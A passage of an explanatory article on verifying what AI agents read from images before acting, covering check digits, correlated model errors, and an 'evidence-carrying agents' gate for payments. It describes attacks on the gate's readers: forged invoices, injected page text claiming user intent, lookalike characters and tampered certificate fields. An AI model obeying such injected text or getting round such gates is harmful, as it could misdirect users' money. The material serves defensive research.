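| 5**8**07 1346 (one 3 read as 8) | 1, 8, 0, 7, 2, 3, 8, 6 | 35 | Fails |
| 5**8**07 1**8**46 (both 3s read as 8s) | 1, 8, 0, 7, 2, 8, 8, 6 | 40 | Passes |

The Luhn formula catches every error in a single digit. The double error passes because each misread 3 adds 5 to the sum, and a photograph that blurs one 3 could easily blur the other. International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a stronger check based on the remainder after division by 97, which would catch this pair of errors. About one in 97 random wrong numbers passes the IBAN check, compared with one in ten for Luhn.

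A failed check doesn't show which digit is wrong. For each of the eight digits in 5807 1346, exactly one replacement would make the number valid, so a model told to "fix" it has eight candidates, only one of which is the plumber's account. The application should get a new reading instead. Check digits also don't protect against fraud, since a fraudster's real account number passes the check.

### Asking the same model to look again

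A second reading by the same model uses the same network and usually the same pixels and conversation, so whatever caused an error the first time is probably still there. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured this with models that click on screenshots. When a click was wrong, a second call to the same model repeated the error in 64% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

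They also tested whether disagreement between two clicks could flag wrong clicks, using 260 screen tasks. The system held back a click if a second click landed more than 1.5% of the screen's longer side away from it. In the table, "caught" is the share of wrong clicks that the system held back, and "held" is the share of all clicks that it held back. Gemini 3.8 was the second model for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Sonnet was the second model for Gemini.

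| Model that clicks | Same model again | Different model | Same model, both zoomed in | Different model, both zoomed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% caught, 4.2% held | 61% caught, 14.2% held | 50% caught, 5.8% held | 70% caught, 12.3% held |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% caught, 8.9% held | 71% caught, 21.5% held | 41% caught, 6.9% held | 78% caught, 14.6% held |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% caught, 9.6% held | 52% caught, 21.5% held | 40% caught, 7.3% held | 68% caught, 14.6% held |

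GPT-6.1 made 23 wrong clicks without zooming. A second click by GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of them and a click by Gemini exposed 14, but the Gemini-based alarm also held back 23 correct clicks. When Shi and colleagues compared the alarms at settings that held back equal numbers, Gemini's caught 9 wrong clicks and GPT-6.1's caught 6. A second model is still the better check in this test, but its lead is smaller than in the table and based on few errors.

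Zooming, by contrast, helps by giving the model detail that shrinking the image had removed. In a separate test on 200 tasks, the model clicked once on the whole screenshot and then again on an enlarged area around that point. This raised the share of correct clicks from 64.5% to 87.5% for Gemini and from 78% to 87% for Sonnet. GPT-6.1 went from 88.5% to 90.0%, which could be chance.

Two slightly different clicks can both hit the right button, but an account number has to match in every digit. A test with printed words is closer to the account number case. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 pictures containing a misspelt word in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as a sign that reads "ieopard" in a scene that suggests "leopard". They told 15 models to return only the text inside a red outline. Every model sometimes replaced the printed word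 with the expected one, at rates from 8% to 59%.

Cropping the picture to the word made models substitute the expected word much less often. GPT-5.2's share of exact readings rose from 67.4% to 89.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85.0% to 93.6%. Blur made all 15 models substitute the expected word more often. Cropping changes the size of the word as well as hiding the scene, so either or both could explain the gain. In a smaller test that only greyed out the surroundings, two Qwen models substituted more words than they had with the scene visible.

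More reasoning didn't help either. At two of three sizes, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before answering replaced the printed word far more often than the ordinary version, for example in 37.9% of pictures compared with 19.5%. At the largest size there was no clear difference. A sensible second reading of the plumber's total would therefore use an enlarged crop in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the old quote. There is much less evidence that a prompt such as "Look carefully and think again" would help.

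### Adding a second or third model

If one model repeats its errors, developers can require several models to agree. Cheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, accepting a reading only if all three matched exactly. Of the 474 readings they accepted, 18 were wrong. That error rate of 3.8% is much lower than any of the three models achieved alone, but the rule left the other 307 pictures without an accepted reading.

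The 18 errors are more than we would expect from independent models. The three models were wrong on about 33%, 15% and 12% of the pictures. Multiplying these rates gives 0.57%, so all three would be wrong on four or five of the 781 pictures, and would agree on the same wrong word even less often. In fact, all three were wrong on at least four times as many. Adding a fourth model removed 165 correct readings and none of the 18 errors, so the error rate among accepted readings rose to 5.8%. These pictures are designed to mislead every model in the same direction, so ordinary invoices should cause fewer shared errors.

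Studies of text questions have also found that models share errors. When several models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In that study, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

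Two models can make the same error even when both are highly confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers, and each model repeated them consistently across its own attempts. That comparison covers only 46 questions. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so models are more likely to make the same error on them than on an eight-digit account number.

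Agreement between models can still be a useful signal. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) measured how much several vision models' transcripts of the same page differed, on the assumption that correct transcripts are more alike than wrong ones. This method scored 42.1% higher at identifying bad transcripts than a model acting as a judge. A developer can reasonably use disagreement to decide which invoices need a closer look, but agreement doesn't prove that a transcript is correct.

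The best second check on text in an image is probably a system that works differently from the first. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic print and compared five open vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs. Every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional program. Traditional programs also make errors on poor scans, but they are less prone to replace an odd string with a likely one.

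How the application uses the extra readings also matters. On 600 further click tasks, a single zoomed attempt by GPT-6.1 missed 13.7% of targets. Three zoomed attempts by GPT-6.1 alone missed 12.7%, and a plain vote among three models missed 12.3%. Shi and colleagues reduced the miss rate to 9.3% by having a model score each candidate click on a close-up and compare the candidates when they disagreed. Their method cost about 3.2 times as much as a single zoomed click.

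### How evidence-carrying agents work

All of these methods leave open who decides whether the evidence is good enough. If the same model proposes the payment and judges the evidence, one false belief can affect both steps. In May 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Yang, who described the false-fact route, proposed a design called evidence-carrying agents that separates the two jobs.

The model first proposes a tool call as usual. It may add an explanation, such as "the total is clearly 1,580", but the gate ignores that text. A schema written in advance lists the facts required for that kind of action. Zhang, Zheng and Yang wrote schemas for clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending and extracting data, with three or four facts each. For a click, the element must exist, match the task and come from a safe source.

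Separate programs then read the evidence. One parses the code of a web page, one runs OCR on the picture, and one reads the accessibility tree, the outline of a page that software provides for screen readers. They issue certificates, which are structured records of the fact that a reader found, its confidence and where the information came from. The gate then applies one rule:

Allow(*a*) ⇔ for every fact *p* that *a* requires, a certificate supports *p* with enough confidence and from an accepted source.

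This resembles Lin, Cao and colleagues' definition of a supported action, but here the model can't establish a fact by asserting it. A certificate's source matters as much as its content, so a certificate that the user gave an instruction must come from the user. A web page containing the words "the user wants you to send this" can't supply one. If a certificate is missing, the gate blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it.

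Payments aren't among the five schemas, but a developer could write one for the plumber's invoice along these lines.

| Required fact | Separate source | When the gate lacks a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The user requested this payment | The application's record of the user's own input | The request appears only in the invoice or an email |
| The account belongs to the plumber | The saved payee record | The invoice gives a new account number |
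| The amount is the sum due | OCR on an enlarged total, and code that adds the line items | The digit is blurred and the line items are illegible |
| Nobody has paid the invoice | The payment history | The history is unavailable |
| The date meets the user's condition | Code that compares the date with a stored "not before Friday" | The application stored no condition or date |

Suppose the model proposes paying 1,530 pounds to the saved account. The OCR program returns 1,580 with low confidence, and the line items are too faint to add up. The gate has certificates for everything except the amount, so it prompts the user to enter it. If the user types 1,580 from the paper invoice, the application records the answer as a user certificate, and the model can propose the corrected payment.

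Now suppose the invoice is forged. The OCR program reads the fraudster's account number perfectly and can certify that those digits are on the page, but not that the account belongs to the plumber. The saved record contains a different number, so the gate blocks the payment until the user has checked the new details with the plumber by calling a known phone number. If the schema accepted the invoice as evidence of who owns the account, the payment would go through even though every reader had worked correctly.

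### A limit on wrongly allowed actions

Consider a payment that should not run because at least one fact is false. The gate can allow it if the schema leaves out that fact, if a programming fault lets the call bypass the gate, or if a reader issues a false certificate. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances, so:

*P*(wrongly allowed) ≤ *P*(missing rule) + *P*(bypass) + Σ *ε*(*p*)

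Here *ε*(*p*) is the chance that the readers falsely accept fact *p*. Suppose the chance of a missing rule is 0.005, the chance of a bypass is 0.001, the chance that the readers accept a wrong amount is 0.02, and the chance that they accept a wrong account is 0.01. The bound is 0.005 + 0.001 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.036, and it holds even if these failures tend to happen together.

The sum is higher than necessary. The gate requires a certificate for every fact, so if the amount and the account are both wrong, a wrong action needs both false certificates, which has a probability of at most 0.01. If only one is wrong, the probability of a false certificate is at most 0.02. The bound in this example could therefore be lowered to 0.026.

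If one payment in fifty contains a false fact, a bound of 0.036 means that the gate wrongly allows at most about one payment in 1,400. Under the cost rule, asking was worthwhile when more than one such payment in 1,580 was wrong, so even this fairly strict gate wouldn't guarantee that the assistant could safely stop asking.

The inputs are also hard to measure, especially the chance of a missing rule. Zhang, Zheng and Yang had experts list 50 required facts for 12 other tools, then asked GPT-5.4 to produce the same lists. It found 46% of the facts by strict matching and 88% by looser matching. Tests with attacks and a final expert review raised this to 100%, with less than a minute of expert time per tool. But the 100% covers only the experts' list, which may itself omit necessary facts. The bound also depends on how often a dangerous action depends on a missing fact, which the share of missing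 facts doesn't measure.

### Whether agreeing readers multiply their reliability

Requiring two readers to accept the same fact should make false acceptance rarer. If their false acceptance rates are 0.02 and 0.01 and their errors are independent, the probability that both accept a false fact is 0.0002. Zhang, Zheng and Yang multiply rates this way for any number of readers and assume pairwise independence, meaning that any two readers err independently. This assumption justifies the multiplication for two readers, but not for three or more.

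A counterexample needs only 1,000 invoices with a false amount and three readers, A, B and C.

| Readers that falsely accept the amount | Invoices |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Only A | 90 |
| Only B | 90 |
| Only C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

Each reader falsely accepts 100 of the 1,000 invoices, a rate of 0.1. Any two readers both accept 10 of them, a rate of 0.01, which is exactly 0.1 × 0.1, so every pair is independent. If all three readers were jointly independent, they would all accept only one invoice, but they all accept ten. Reader C therefore adds no protection once A and B have both accepted.

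If the errors of three readers are pairwise independent, the chance that all three are wrong is at most the product of the two lowest error rates, here 0.01. If nothing is known about how their errors are related, the limit is the lowest single rate, 0.1. The earlier calculation with two readings of one invoice was similarly sensitive to shared errors.

The researchers also tested coordinated attacks on two readers at once, but the results can't show whether the readers' errors are linked. In one group, each reader had already resisted its part of the attack every time, and in the other, each had failed every time, so the joint success rates had to be 0% and 100%. Multiplying the readers' individual failure rates gives the correct joint rate in both cases, however closely their errors are linked. A useful test would need readers that fail only some of the time.

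The three readers' errors are likely to be linked, because the author of a malicious web page can influence its code, appearance and accessibility labels together. A photographed invoice has no page code or accessibility tree, so of the three readers, only OCR can be used. When the gate used a single reader, 40% of the false-fact attacks got through. An invoice payment therefore needs a second source outside the photograph, such as the payee record.

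### What the tests found

No unsafe action got through the finished gate in any of the four main tests. The table lists the tests from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Test | Unsafe cases | Wrongly allowed | 95% upper bound | Harmless tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks aimed at the readers | 1,700 | 0 | 0.22% | Not tested |
| Constructed tasks with all three readers | 140 | 0 | 2.67% | 60 of 60 |
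| Tasks in a live browser | 85 | 0 | 4.3% | 30 of 35 |
| Replay with certificates assumed correct | 4,805 | 0 | 0.08% | 2,683 of 2,683 |

Zhang, Zheng and Yang quote upper bounds of 2.67% and 4.3% next to totals of 200 and 120 tasks, but those totals include harmless tasks. When there are zero failures in *n* cases, their method gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 2.67% for 140 cases and 4.3% for 85. The full totals would have given 1.9% and 3.1%. The quoted percentages are therefore correct for the unsafe tasks, but readers who take the totals as the sample sizes will think the tests were larger than they were.

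The attacks on the readers are the hardest test because each one tried to produce a false certificate. They included lookalike characters, invisible page elements and false claims about where data came from. Of 1,500 attacks, 15% got past the gate before the researchers made four repairs, and none of 1,700 did afterwards. Removing only the repair against lookalike characters in pictures let every attack of that type through again.

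However, the 0.22% upper bound for these attacks is too low. The 1,700 cases are 17 types of attack with 100 versions each, and within each type, any given reader was fooled by either all the versions or none. The extra versions add little evidence, so the test is closer to 17 separate trials. Zero failures in 17 trials gives an upper bound of about 18%. Four of the five attacks on the accessibility reader still fooled it after the repairs, and the gate stopped them only because it didn't rely on that reader alone.

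In another stress test, none of 493 attempts to change the content of the evidence got an unsafe action past the gate. Removing or renaming fields in the records that the software reads got one through in 428 of 600 attempts. An attacker would need access to the company's systems to do that, so this is an ordinary computer security problem, but the gate offers little protection against it.

The constructed tasks and browser tasks ran the readers on actual pages and images, so they test more of the system than the replay does. But they are small, and the people who built the defence wrote them. The replay is the largest test and has the lowest bound, but it provides the least evidence about live use. It supplied correct certificates for recorded plans, so it mainly shows that the gate's code follows its rule and can't detect failures caused by misreading an image, such as one with a blurred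 8.

In that replay, every unsafe action ran when the design was changed so that either the model could write its own certificates or the gate ignored where evidence came from. This supports keeping both safeguards, but it doesn't show how often the complete system would fail with real documents.

### Legitimate actions held back

In the browser test, the gate allowed 30 of 35 harmless actions and asked the user to confirm the other five (14%) because it couldn't verify the websites they would open. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 29%. At a rate of 14%, an assistant that performs 1,000 similar actions a day would interrupt its users about 140 times, often enough for them to start approving requests without reading them.

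These interruptions come from the same rule that stops some fraud. In one constructed attack, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill at a plausible but untrusted address. A GPT-5.4 judge allowed the payment because the user had named the site, but the gate blocked it because the site wasn't on an approved list. The gate would also block a payment to an honest plumber whose new website wasn't on the list.

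A missing reader reduces task completion much more. In a set of 600 tasks that each depended on one type of evidence, removing either OCR or the accessibility reader cut the share of completed harmless tasks from 100% to 66.7%, because every task that needed the missing reader failed. The gate remained safe, but users would have had to do a third of the work themselves. An assistant for photographed invoices could have the same problem whenever a picture is too poor for OCR.

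Adding a safety prompt to the gate in the replay blocked no further unsafe actions and lowered harmless completions from 100% to 95.9%. The checks add little delay. The gate's own decision takes a few millionths of a second and the readers take less than 0.2 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for a GPT-5.4 judge.

### Replication and audio

No one appears to have independently replicated these results as of October 2026. The original team's tests included a simulated attacker that changed its approach up to five times after a refusal, and it never succeeded. A public competition with hundreds of people looking for a weakness, like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe, would be a much harder test.

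Other researchers have proposed related designs. *PACE* (2026) freezes a tool call and checks its origins against recorded evidence before running it. It argues that checking a tool when it is first installed is too early, because the call's arguments and the user's request don't exist yet. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses certificates to decide whether an agent has finished its task. The certificates link each value in the answer to a recorded tool result and certify only that the record supports the value, "not external truth". These designs suggest the idea has wider appeal, but they don't confirm the error rates of evidence-carrying agents.

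Nobody appears to have extended the method to audio. A developer could add a second speech recogniser to certify the amount and the payee, and other readers to certify who spoke and whether they were addressing the assistant. The transcript that the language model has already used can't count as a second source. Both recognisers would also receive the same background noise, such as a passing lorry, so they could make the same mistake. A cloned voice could cause the reader that checks the speaker to issue a false certificate.

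Dropped words are harder to handle. When the user says "Pay this, but not before Friday", the schema can check the date only if the application has recorded the condition. If the recogniser loses everything after "this", the request is still genuine and the account and amount are still correct, so the gate lets the payment go out on Wednesday. The gate could catch this error by requiring the user to explicitly confirm a payment date, but the user would then have to answer another question.
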